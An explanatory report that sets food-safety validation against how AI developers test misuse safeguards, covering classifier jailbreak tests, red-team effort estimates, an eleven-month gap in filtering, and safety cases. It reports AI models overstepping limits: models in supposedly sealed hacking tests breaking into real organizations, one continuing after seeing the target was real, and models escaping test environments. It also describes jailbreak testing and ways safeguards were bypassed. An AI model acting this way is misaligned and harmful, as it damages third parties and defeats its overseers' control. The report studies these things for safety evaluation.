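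Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, used a stronger design, difference-in-differences, on data from 1998 to 2008. This method compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in an unaffected group, so that trends common to both cancel out. They estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favorably with its cost. The number of illnesses prevented is more than twice the yearly number in the reported outbreaks of 1999 to 2001, so the estimate presumably covers a wider range of products or includes increases in illness that would have occurred without the rule. It also assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule.

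### The 1996 meat and poultry rule

FSIS phased in its HACCP rule between 1997 and 2000, along with *Salmonella* testing of raw products. Before the rule, about 20% of whole broiler chickens and 45% of ground chicken samples tested positive, compared with 9% for hogs and 3% for beef. An early FSIS report found lower rates in broilers, hogs and ground beef after the rule. But FSIS has since acknowledged that illness did not visibly fall along with these rates.

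The main source on illness is FoodNet, a CDC network that since 1996 has tracked laboratory-diagnosed infections at ten sites. Louis, Weller and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Illnesses Caused by Four Foodborne Pathogens Over Four Decades*, compiled its figures for comparison with national targets. These are cases per 100,000 people:

| Infection | 1997 | 2009 | 2016–2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
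| *Salmonella* | 13.6 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| *Campylobacter* | 24.6 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 20.6 (2023) |
| *E. coli* O157:H7 | 2.1 | 1.0 | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| *Listeria* | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

The last two columns leave out infections caught abroad and include results from newer kinds of test, so they can be compared with each other but not with the first two. Louis and colleagues warn against comparing decades.

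Between 1997 and 2009, three of the four infections became much less common, but *Salmonella*, the one for which the 1996 rule set standards, did not. *Campylobacter* infections fell by almost half, although the rule set no standard for them. Better hygiene in plants could reduce both, but if the *Salmonella* standards had caused the improvement, *Salmonella* infections should have fallen too.

FoodNet started only a year before the rule, so it can't show the earlier trend. To cover those years, Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009) used Medicare hospital records from 1991 to 2004 in *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*. Among about 200 million records, they found 27,790 with a *Salmonella* diagnosis. They fitted one trend before 1997 and another from 1997 on, corrected for the yearly summer peak, and tested whether the slope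 changed.

Hospitalizations fell nationally by about 4.6% a year both before and after the HACCP rule (p = 0.92 for a difference), so there is no evidence of a national effect. However, a decline of anywhere from about 1% to 7.5% a year after 1997 would fit the data, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Regional trends also changed in opposite directions. In the Pacific states, the rate had been level and then fell by about 11% a year. In Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee, it had been falling by about 8% a year and then levelled off. A national rule is unlikely to have caused both changes. The researchers also had to assume that every plant started HACCP in the first week of 1997, and they had no control group, so hospitalizations might have been higher without the rule.

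*History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide* repeats a much more favorable estimate, by the Department of Agriculture's economists, that HACCP had cut US foodborne illness by 20% by 2003. But *Salmonella* hospitalizations among older people were falling by 4.6% a year, which adds up to about 25% over six years. If other foodborne illness was following the same trend, a 20% fall by 2003 would have happened without the rule.

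Economic evaluations also depend on the uncertain number of illnesses prevented. The USDA Economic Research Service, in its assessment of the HACCP rule, treated the money saved by preventing illness as the main benefit. It started from estimates of 6 to 33 million foodborne illnesses a year, so a 20% reduction could mean anywhere from 1.2 million to 6.6 million fewer illnesses.

### Why the counts are hard to interpret

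Laboratories used to find *Salmonella* by growing it from a patient's sample. Since 2013 they have increasingly used tests that detect its genetic material or proteins, often as part of a panel for many pathogens, so a doctor can find *Salmonella* without suspecting it. *Effect of Diagnostic Test Type on Detection of Salmonella Infections* (Tierney, Louis and colleagues, 2026) compared 2006–2014 with 2015–2023. Infections diagnosed by growing the bacteria fell from 15.7 to 9.9 per 100,000, while those found with newer tests rose from 0.2 to 6.2, so the total stayed at about 16.

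The newer tests find more mild cases, which could hide a real decline within that flat total. The fall from 15.7 to 9.9 exaggerates any decline, because many patients who now get a newer test would once have had a culture. If infections found by a newer test and then confirmed by culture are included, the fall is only from 15.7 to 14.3. The newer tests do not explain the lack of decline in *Salmonella* between 1997 and 2009, before they were common.

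Most people with food poisoning are never tested, so national totals depend on a multiplier for missed cases. The estimate for *Campylobacter* rose from 845,000 infections in 2011 to 1.9 million in 2019, according to *Epidemiology of Campylobacteriosis Reported to the Foodborne Diseases Active Surveillance Network (FoodNet)*. The increase reflected better detection and a higher estimate of how many cases go undiagnosed.

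Investigators usually learn which food made people ill only when there is an outbreak. *Reported Incidence of Infections Caused by Pathogens Transmitted Commonly Through Food* (Shah, Jervis and colleagues, 2024) reports that outbreaks accounted for 7.6% of FoodNet's *Salmonella* infections and 0.3% of its *Campylobacter* infections in 2023. Even when there was an outbreak, investigators named the food in only 56% of those reported from 1995 to 2005.

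*Salmonella* comes from produce, water and contact with animals as well as from meat and poultry. If meat and poultry caused 40% of infections and the HACCP rule prevented a fifth of those, the total would fall by 8%, from 13.6 to 12.5 per 100,000. A small increase from other sources would hide that drop. Large outbreaks from raw produce and peanut butter did push the total up in 2008 and 2009.

By 1992 Americans were eating more chicken than beef, and chicken carried *Salmonella* far more often. If contamination falls by a quarter while people eat a third more chicken, their exposure to *Salmonella* stays the same. Other policies also overlapped with the HACCP rule. FSIS had treated *E. coli* O157:H7 in raw ground beef as illegal since 1994 and introduced *Listeria* rules for ready-to-eat meat in 2003, so the declines in those infections can't be credited to HACCP alone.

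### What separates the clear successes

Commercial canning and milk pasteurization heat all of the food enough to kill the hazard they target, and a closed container then keeps new contamination out. The record is worse for foods that lack one or both of these conditions. Cheese can pick up *Listeria* after pasteurization. In the 2000 orange juice outbreak, the treatment did not reach all of the juice, and it was not sealed in a package immediately afterwards. Raw chicken has no kill step until someone cooks it at home.

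Success is also easier to see when there is something to compare against, such as raw milk or home-canned food. An illness that follows a particular product is easier to trace than a *Salmonella* infection that could have come from dozens of sources. Large effects are easier to see too. If laboratories diagnosed twice as many infections, the increase could easily hide a 20% fall in risk but not an 840-fold difference.

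These successes are better evidence for steps that kill pathogens than for HACCP as a system, because dairies and canners adopted those steps decades before HACCP existed. The flat *Salmonella* rate doesn't prove that the 1996 rule failed, since the other changes could have hidden a modest benefit, but nobody has convincingly measured one.

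## What do AI developers measure about their safeguards?

Companies that build advanced AI models also have hazards to control, and some publish measurements of how well they control them. One hazard is that a model that knows a lot of biology could guide someone with little training through biological weapons work that would otherwise need an expert.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around this training. So some developers add classifiers, programs that screen what users type and what the model writes, and block anything that looks like help with a weapon. They also check accounts, and may turn off the classifiers for vetted customers such as drug companies. They monitor how people use the model so that staff can close an account or fix a weakness.

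A prompt that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a forbidden subject. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives universal jailbreaks the highest priority in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). It expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be of little use.

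### Test attacks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports Anthropic's tests of classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers generated thousands of artificial jailbreak prompts, and 86% succeeded against the model with only its refusal training. With classifiers added, 4.4% succeeded, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that refusal training let through.

A filter that blocked every request would score even better, so the researchers also measured false alarms. With the classifiers, the system's refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals per million. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or 500 requests per million. If one request in a million were dangerous, that version would still block about 500 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

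Artificial prompts can't show what a determined person would think of. For the 2025 work, Anthropic offered rewards to outside attackers, called red teamers, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another AI model graded each answer by how much of the harmful detail it contained. Nobody found a single method that, on most of the questions, drew out about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and surveyed the attackers to check the estimate.

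As with food samples in which no bacteria grow, finding no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours is consistent with an expected number as high as three, or about one per 1,600 hours. At that rate, a hundred people who each spent 16 hours a month would find about one a month.

That calculation assumes that every hour of effort has the same chance of success. D-values assume something similar about bacteria, but the assumption is harder to defend for people, who learn as they go and share what they find. The result also depends on who took part, much as a D-value depends on whether the bacteria tested include a heat-resistant strain.

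Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get the 2026 version to answer eight questions. No attack got answers to all eight that were comparable to an unprotected model's, and the attackers found one high-risk weakness in about 198,000 queries. The researchers counted only queries from people who had more than 5% of their requests blocked by the classifiers, because including people who used their free access for ordinary work would have made the weakness look rarer.

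An answer counted as a success for the attacker if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer. This cutoff works a bit like a laboratory's detection limit. An attack that recovered 45% of the detail on every question would count as a failure, and nobody knows whether 45% would be enough to help someone build a weapon.

Anthropic also released a different system from the one people attacked in 2025. The early version they attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 lists the large human trial under earlier classifier versions, and adds automated and human tests of the classifiers Anthropic was about to deploy. Since then, Anthropic has changed the classifiers repeatedly, partly to reduce costs. It generally runs a dedicated round of rewarded attacks before deploying a significant change.

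### Checking that the filters are on

Test attacks show that a design can work, but as with a cooking process, someone also has to show that it runs as designed in daily use. Anthropic sends identical test prompts to its own platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud, and checks that all three block the same content. The February report gives no results from this check.

That report also lists users whom the classifiers don't restrict. One large life sciences company may have up to 10,000 exemptions, US government users with security clearances can have unfiltered access on isolated networks, and a few hundred other people have exemptions.

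The list left out a much larger group. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic through the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the account of this gap that the company published in August. About 50,000 people had access without the classifiers and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, often with screening too weak to stop the kind of person the classifiers are meant to stop.

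The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. The equivalent in a food plant would be some of the meat bypassing the oven, even though the oven and thermometer worked well. Sending the same test prompts to three platforms would not reveal a setting that exempts particular users.

Anthropic later ran one of its models over everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate test attacks. This is somewhat reassuring, but that depends on how well the reviewing model recognizes dangerous requests.

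### Response times

In 2025 Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February 2026, it knew of none that had been public since it launched the classifiers. But it had found some privately, through its reward program and other testing, and these "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It didn't publish how long the fixes took.

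The same report treats any period when the output classifiers are down and the model answers harmful questions as somewhat worse than one when a jailbreak is available. By that reasoning, the safeguards were down for the contractors every day for eleven months.

OpenAI has published some response times, mostly for controlling its own models during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a rule from August under which the company halts a flagged process if nobody clears the alert within 30 minutes. In November, OpenAI described a way to stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

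Both clocks start after someone or something has noticed a problem. For the contractor traffic, noticing took eleven months.

### When "no internet access" was false

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed another condition it had assumed but not checked. The company tests its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and find hidden information. It runs these tests without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products, because the aim is to measure what the model can do. Safety therefore depends heavily on the test environment being sealed.

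Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompt told each model it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the environment.

Three models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 continued after similar evidence.

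The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic didn't start looking until July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day. The two affected organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

Six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed were involved. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Finished-product testing of food has the same weakness. It would have been far easier to check the condition itself by trying to open a web page from one of the test machines. Anthropic lists careful validation of every route to the internet and live monitoring of the logs among the measures that would have helped.

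The company argues that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks, but it cites no test of this. It also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure. The operational failure is hard to dispute. A test that relies on a single barrier needs evidence that the barrier is in place, however the model behaves without it.

### Is there less harm?

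None of these measurements shows how many people the safeguards protect. Terrorists have rarely used biological weapons, so a safeguard that halved the risk would have no visible effect in a few years of data. Researchers struggled to detect the effect of meat rules on *Salmonella* even with thousands of cases a year.

Developers can measure how much a model helps without its safeguards. In one Anthropic trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. The second score is about 2.5 times the first, and the margin of error gives a range of 2.0 to 3.0 times, which includes an older threshold of 2.8 for stronger protection. Every plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards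 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

The trial measures the hazard before any control is applied, like counting *Salmonella* in raw chicken. Anthropic didn't repeat it for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, and reported the older model's result instead. Anthropic also says it is hard to estimate from such scores how much help a real attacker would get over several months. The May 2025 safeguards report includes preliminary results from a trial that used a recently discovered jailbreak. That trial comes closer to measuring the safeguards, because it tests what an attacker gains when they are on but have been bypassed.

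Developers also learn from the misuse they catch. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) tries to estimate how much AI added to the harm in known misuse cases by looking at the speed, scale and depth of what people did. These cases show that monitoring catches some misuse, but they can't show how much it misses.

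| Measurement | Published result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attacks, 2025 | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% | The design can work |
| Ordinary requests refused, 2026 | About 0.05% | The design is practical |
| Human attacks, 2025 | No universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours | The design can work |
| Same prompts on three platforms | None | The filters run as designed |
| Review of contractor traffic | Filters off for 11 months | The filters did not run as designed |
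| Time to stop a research model | 35 seconds | The design can work; with logs from real alerts, that it runs as designed |
| Search for public jailbreaks | None known by February 2026 | The filters hold up in use, if the search was good |
| Weapons planning trial | Scores 2.5 times higher with AI | The size of the hazard without safeguards |
| Accounts blocked | Some, in September 2026 | Monitoring catches some misuse |

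### Turning measurements into an argument

Several groups have tried to connect such results to a conclusion about risk, most of them using the idea of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have used safety cases for longer.

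The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set out five steps in its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. A developer states what the safeguards have to achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to keep assessing them after release, and argues that all this is enough. The order matters because a developer that tests first can pick a requirement that its results already meet.

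*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through the argument for an imaginary developer. The developer pays red teamers to break the safeguards and records how much effort it takes. It uses the results to model how many would-be attackers would give up, how many would persist, and how much harm would follow. If someone finds an easier jailbreak after release, the estimated risk rises, and the developer has to act before the risk crosses a threshold. The example allows one month for this, which the paper calls an arbitrary placeholder. A real developer's argument would depend partly on how much time it had to respond, and the only evidence Anthropic has published on this is that its repairs were slower than it wanted.

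*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two arguments a developer can make. The developer can use tests on stand-in tasks to argue that its model is unable to cause a given harm. If the model is able to cause it, the developer has to base its argument on its safeguards instead. The first argument weakens as models become more capable.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) comes closest to the critical limits in food, with two kinds of threshold. A key risk indicator is a warning level, such as a certain model capability. Once a model reaches it, the developer must meet a key control indicator, which is a measurable target for its safeguards. The framework derives the target by assigning a probability to each step of a harmful scenario.

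Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people a year try to get help with a weapon, 10% of them beat the safeguards, and 1% of those go on to succeed. The expected number of attacks is

20 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year

If the developer will tolerate only 0.01, it can allow no more than 5% of those people to beat the safeguards. That 5% is the control indicator, which plays the same role as the required log reduction in a cooking step. Its reliability depends on the guesses on either side of it in the calculation.

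Developers have been slow to adopt such targets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 6% on control indicators. The developer promised "rigorous security protocols" without defining "rigorous." It also gave risk scores out of 64 before and after safeguards, but set no limit for the score after safeguards.

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and a later escape, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

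The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of OpenAI's guidelines. They call for developers to keep unalterable records of what models do and to use monitors that pause a run automatically. Developers should also track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. That level would be a critical limit once somebody chose the number and justified it. The guidelines cover training only, so they don't apply to the misuse of released models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*) wasn't sure they would be enough, but thought they would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried them out in full.

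OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had begun using safety cases by November. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of the research environment, which tests the barrier that Anthropic had assumed would hold.

### What outsiders have checked

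Outsiders take part in much of this work, but the developer usually grades the results. Anthropic, for example, uses outside red teamers but picks the questions and runs the grading itself. In the weapons planning trial, though, the consulting firm Deloitte did the grading.

For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February report. METR also read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The review covers the risk of AI speeding up research, not the classifiers against biological weapons. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in late October METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

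AISI tests developers' safeguards itself. In October 2026 it also published an examination of why Mythos 5 carried out an unsanctioned attack, which is evidence more about the model's behavior than about any filter.

Anthropic was arranging a METR review of the July incidents, with access to all the transcripts. After the first disclosure, members of Congress asked in a letter from Casar's office which models, dates and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that there had been only three incidents. By October the count had risen to four, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*, which describes the company's filing for a stock market listing. In the filing, Anthropic also warns investors that its safeguards against weapons could "fail to operate as intended".

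## What would an equivalent validation chain for AI safeguards need?

A developer would need five things to have evidence for its biological-weapons filter as good as the evidence for holding beef at 145°F for four minutes. The first three are a tolerable risk stated in advance, a unit for measuring how much the filter reduces that risk, and a standard set of test attackers whose results predict those of real attackers. The developer would also need a list of the conditions under which those results hold, and a limit the filter must meet for the service to keep running. Companies, researchers and legislators have worked on parts of all five, but no outside body appears to have set a number that a safeguard must reach.

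### A tolerable risk

Legislators have defined the harm more precisely than its acceptable probability. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, which became the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in 2026, covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition doesn't include a probability below which the risk is acceptable. The advisers behind the US juice rule named an acceptable risk of illness of 1 in 100,000 per year for someone who drinks juice every day.

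In Europe each company picks its own figure for acceptable risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that reproduces the code, companies that sign it commit to specifying criteria for an acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. Two signatories could choose tolerances a thousandfold apart. FSIS rejected a similar idea for meat plants because it wouldn't provide enough accountability.

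People also disagree about which AI outcomes are acceptable. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, point out that safety engineers usually work where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, such as a plane that could crash, whereas the harms of AI are contested and depend on context. This disagreement is a serious obstacle to validating safeguards against biased or offensive output. It matters less for mass poisoning, where people mostly disagree about how low the probability must be.

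A regulator that can't settle on a probability can still publish the costs and harms behind its choice. FDA's *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2016), its rule against deliberate contamination, calculates a break-even point instead of quantifying the benefits. The rule costs roughly $280 million to $490 million a year. It would pay for itself if it prevented one catastrophic terrorist attack, with thousands of deaths, every 270 to 460 years. If attacks were only as harmful as past ones in the United States, it would have to prevent 28 to 48 a year. A break-even point doesn't define a tolerable risk, but critics can check the costs and harms used to calculate it.

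### A unit for the reduction

Food microbiologists can compare two heat treatments because both come down to a log reduction. A developer could calculate the same thing:

log reduction = log₁₀(success rate without the safeguard / success rate with it)

Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, a 1.3-log reduction on that set of prompts.

The harder decision is what to count. Take an invented developer that can let no more than 5% of would-be attackers get past its safeguards. Counted by person, the safeguards have to achieve 1.3 logs. But a determined person may try thousands of times. If each person makes 5,000 attempts, and every attempt has the same small chance of working, that chance can be at most about

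0.05 / 5,000 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Counted by attempt, the same safeguards have to achieve 5 logs. A developer that quoted a log figure without saying what it had counted could mislead readers by nearly four logs.

Log reductions from separate safeguards don't automatically add up. FSIS likewise wants evidence before a plant adds the reduction from a spray to the reduction from cooking. If 1% of prompts get past refusal training and 1% get past a filter, the two together let through one in 10,000 only if their failures are unrelated. If a tenth of the prompts that get past the first also get past the second, one in 1,000 gets through, and the total reduction is 3 logs instead of 4.

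This arithmetic can't be done for loss of control, the risk that people inside a company can no longer check, reverse or stop what its AI systems do. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) found no established way to split that hazard into measurable steps, no past catastrophe to take rates from, and no mature test of how inclined a model is to cause one. A validation chain modeled on food safety would therefore have to begin with misuse by people.

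### A standard set of attackers

Food laboratories can repeat each other's work partly because strains have catalog numbers. Another laboratory can repeat the almond experiments with the same strains, *E. faecium* NRRL B-2354 and *Salmonella* PT 30. The AI counterpart would probably combine a fixed attack program with a panel of people whose skills and hours the tester records.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) built something close to the program in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. Outsiders would need access to that version of the model to repeat this exactly.

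An attack program can stand in for human attackers only if someone has tested both on the same safeguards, as researchers compare a surrogate with a pathogen. If the program broke three of ten filters and skilled people broke eight of the same ten, the program would resemble a surrogate that dies faster than the pathogen. Withstanding the program would then be weak evidence that a filter could withstand skilled people. Anthropic has used both artificial prompts and human attackers, but on different versions of its classifiers, so its published results don't allow this comparison.

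Publishing the attack set would also cause a problem that culture collections don't have, because a developer could train its filter to block every published prompt without making it any better at blocking new ones. Whoever kept the standard set would have to hold part of it back and replace it regularly.

The EU code is a step in the right direction. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based on the code, includes testing that meets scientific standards for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, with appropriate safety margins. The comparison with real attackers would have to show external validity, meaning that results hold outside the test. A company using the template still has to decide what margin is appropriate.

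### How many attacks would support a 5-log claim?

As with food samples that all test negative, if n independent attacks all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below roughly 3/n. To claim that fewer than one attack in 100,000 succeeds, a developer would need

3 / 0.00001 = 300,000

attacks without a single success. The last column in this illustration assumes that a person needs ten minutes per attack.

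| Claimed reduction | Highest success rate | Attacks needed, all failing | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 logs | 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 3 logs | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 4 logs | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 5 logs | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 hours |
| 7 logs | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 5 million hours |

One gram of inoculated beef can hold ten million *Salmonella* cells. If a laboratory cooks that gram and finds no survivors, using a test that could detect even one, it can support a 6.5-log reduction claim in an afternoon. The comparison with AI safeguards makes the food evidence look slightly stronger than it is. All ten million cells went through the same oven run, so the result is good evidence of how cells die in that run but shows little about how runs differ.

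Software can send 300,000 prompts without much trouble, so the count by itself isn't what stops a developer. The trouble is that attacks aren't independent, because people learn from each other and prompts built on the same trick tend to work or fail together. Statisticians allow for such grouping with an effective number of trials,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ (rho) measures, from 0 to 1, how alike the results within a group are. Suppose a tester runs 300 tricks with 1,000 variations of each. If ρ is 0.1, the 300,000 attacks are worth about 3,000 independent ones and support a 3-log claim. If every variation shares the fate of its trick, they are worth 300, and the claim drops to 2 logs.

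Attackers found one high-risk weakness in about 198,000 queries to Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, and the same caution applies to that result. If the queries had been independent, it would support a claim of about 4.6 logs. But they came from a limited number of people trying a limited number of ideas, so the real figure is lower, and nobody outside the company can say by how much.

Attackers differ from bacteria even more after one succeeds because, unlike a *Salmonella* cell that survives the oven, an attacker can share the method. Once someone posts a working jailbreak, the next person's chance of success rises from one in 100,000 to nearly certain until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

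### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones and colleagues tried to avoid the need for huge samples. A model's answers vary, so a query that fails once may work on the hundredth try. They called the chance that a given query produces the harmful answer its elicitation probability. Measuring this for each query is informative even when every attack fails, because a query that works once in 1,000 tries is more worrying than one that works once in a billion.

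The team then looked at the worst query in a sample. As the number of queries grows, the worst one gets worse, and it does so along a fairly regular curve. If L is the number of logs by which the worst query falls short of certain success, so that a 1% chance is 2 logs, the pattern is

L(n) = C × n^(−k)

where n is the number of queries and C and k are constants fitted to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Each tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies L by the same factor. Here is an invented case in which the factor is two-thirds:

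| Queries | L | Chance that the worst query works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 3.00 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 2.00 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.89 | 13% |

A developer that tested 1,000 queries and found none with more than a 1% chance of success would learn to expect that a service receiving 100,000 queries would get one that succeeds about one time in eight. Many weak queries can also add up to a large risk. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

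When the team used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst query were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the same scores. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

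This accuracy is impressive for such small samples, but it is too coarse to replace a validation study. A factor of ten is one log, twice the gap between FSIS's beef and poultry standards. Forecasts that are too low about a third of the time would need a wide margin, perhaps a log or two, before anyone used them as a limit.

The method also relies on extrapolation, much like a D-value. The team never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond its sample. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six, twice the longest distance it tested, though the team suggested that reaching billions would need only slightly more extrapolation. Donut researchers declined to trust D-values extrapolated that far beyond their data.

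The forecasts' most important assumption is that test queries and real ones are drawn from the same distribution. The simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may. So a developer can use the forecasts to estimate how a known kind of attack will scale with traffic, but not to predict a kind that nobody has tried.

### Operating conditions and retesting

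A meat plant that relies on a published study has to match its humidity and warm-up time as well as its temperature. For a filter, the equivalent list would include at least:

- the versions of the model and the filter, and the score at which the filter blocks;
- every route to the model, including cloud platforms and contractors' tools;
- every exempt user and the reason for the exemption;
- the languages, file types and lengths of conversation that the tests covered;
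- the number of blocked requests after which the developer suspends an account.

The last item can greatly change the required reduction. In the invented example, the developer needed 5 logs per attempt because the attacker had 5,000 attempts. If the developer suspends accounts after 50 attempts and people can't open new ones, a success rate of one in 1,000 keeps each person's chance of succeeding at about 5%. That is a 3-log reduction, which 3,000 independent attacks could support. The developer would then need evidence about how easily people open new accounts, which probably takes less work to collect than results from 297,000 more attacks.

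Anthropic's checks on three platforms cover part of this list. Complete checks should have included the contractors whose traffic went unfiltered for eleven months.

Small changes can also add up without anyone reviewing their combined effect. Carlucci and colleagues used companies' public documents to model a typical developer and examine its controls on coding agents used in-house. The documents describe the controls that enforce rules, such as lists of permitted commands, but don't identify who writes the rules. Code reviewers check changes one at a time, so fifty harmless-looking exceptions could together open a gap that no reviewer saw.

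Food law offers a model for deciding when to reassess safeguards. Under eCFR's *Food Defense Measures*, the current text of FDA's rule on deliberate contamination, a plant must reanalyze its plan after a significant change that could create a new vulnerability, after learning of one, or after finding that a protection isn't properly in place. It must also reanalyze the plan at least every three years. An AI developer could adopt the first three triggers almost word for word, but would need a shorter interval, since three years would span several generations of models.

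### A limit that stops the service

A developer needs a proxy it can measure all day, like temperature in a food plant. The developer can send forbidden requests to its own service and count how many get through.

Suppose testing has shown that a filter misses 0.5% of a fixed set of forbidden requests, and the developer sends it 1,000 of them every hour. The developer should expect about five misses an hour. If the limit is set at fewer than 15, a filter that is working normally will breach it by chance about once in six months. If a faulty update raises the miss rate to 2%, expected misses rise to 20 an hour, and each hourly check has about a 90% chance of catching the fault. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is ordinary quality control. The test requests have to come from every type of account, because tests sent only from ordinary accounts would not have detected the problem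 with the contractors' traffic.

FDA describes the same kind of check for a door with a keycard lock. The plant leaves the door unlocked from time to time and sees whether the system raises an alarm.

Jones and colleagues suggest also monitoring the highest elicitation probability among recent real queries, as a running measure of how close the model is to a harmful answer. Unlike a fixed set of prompts, this would reflect what users actually do, but it would also be subject to the forecasting method's errors.

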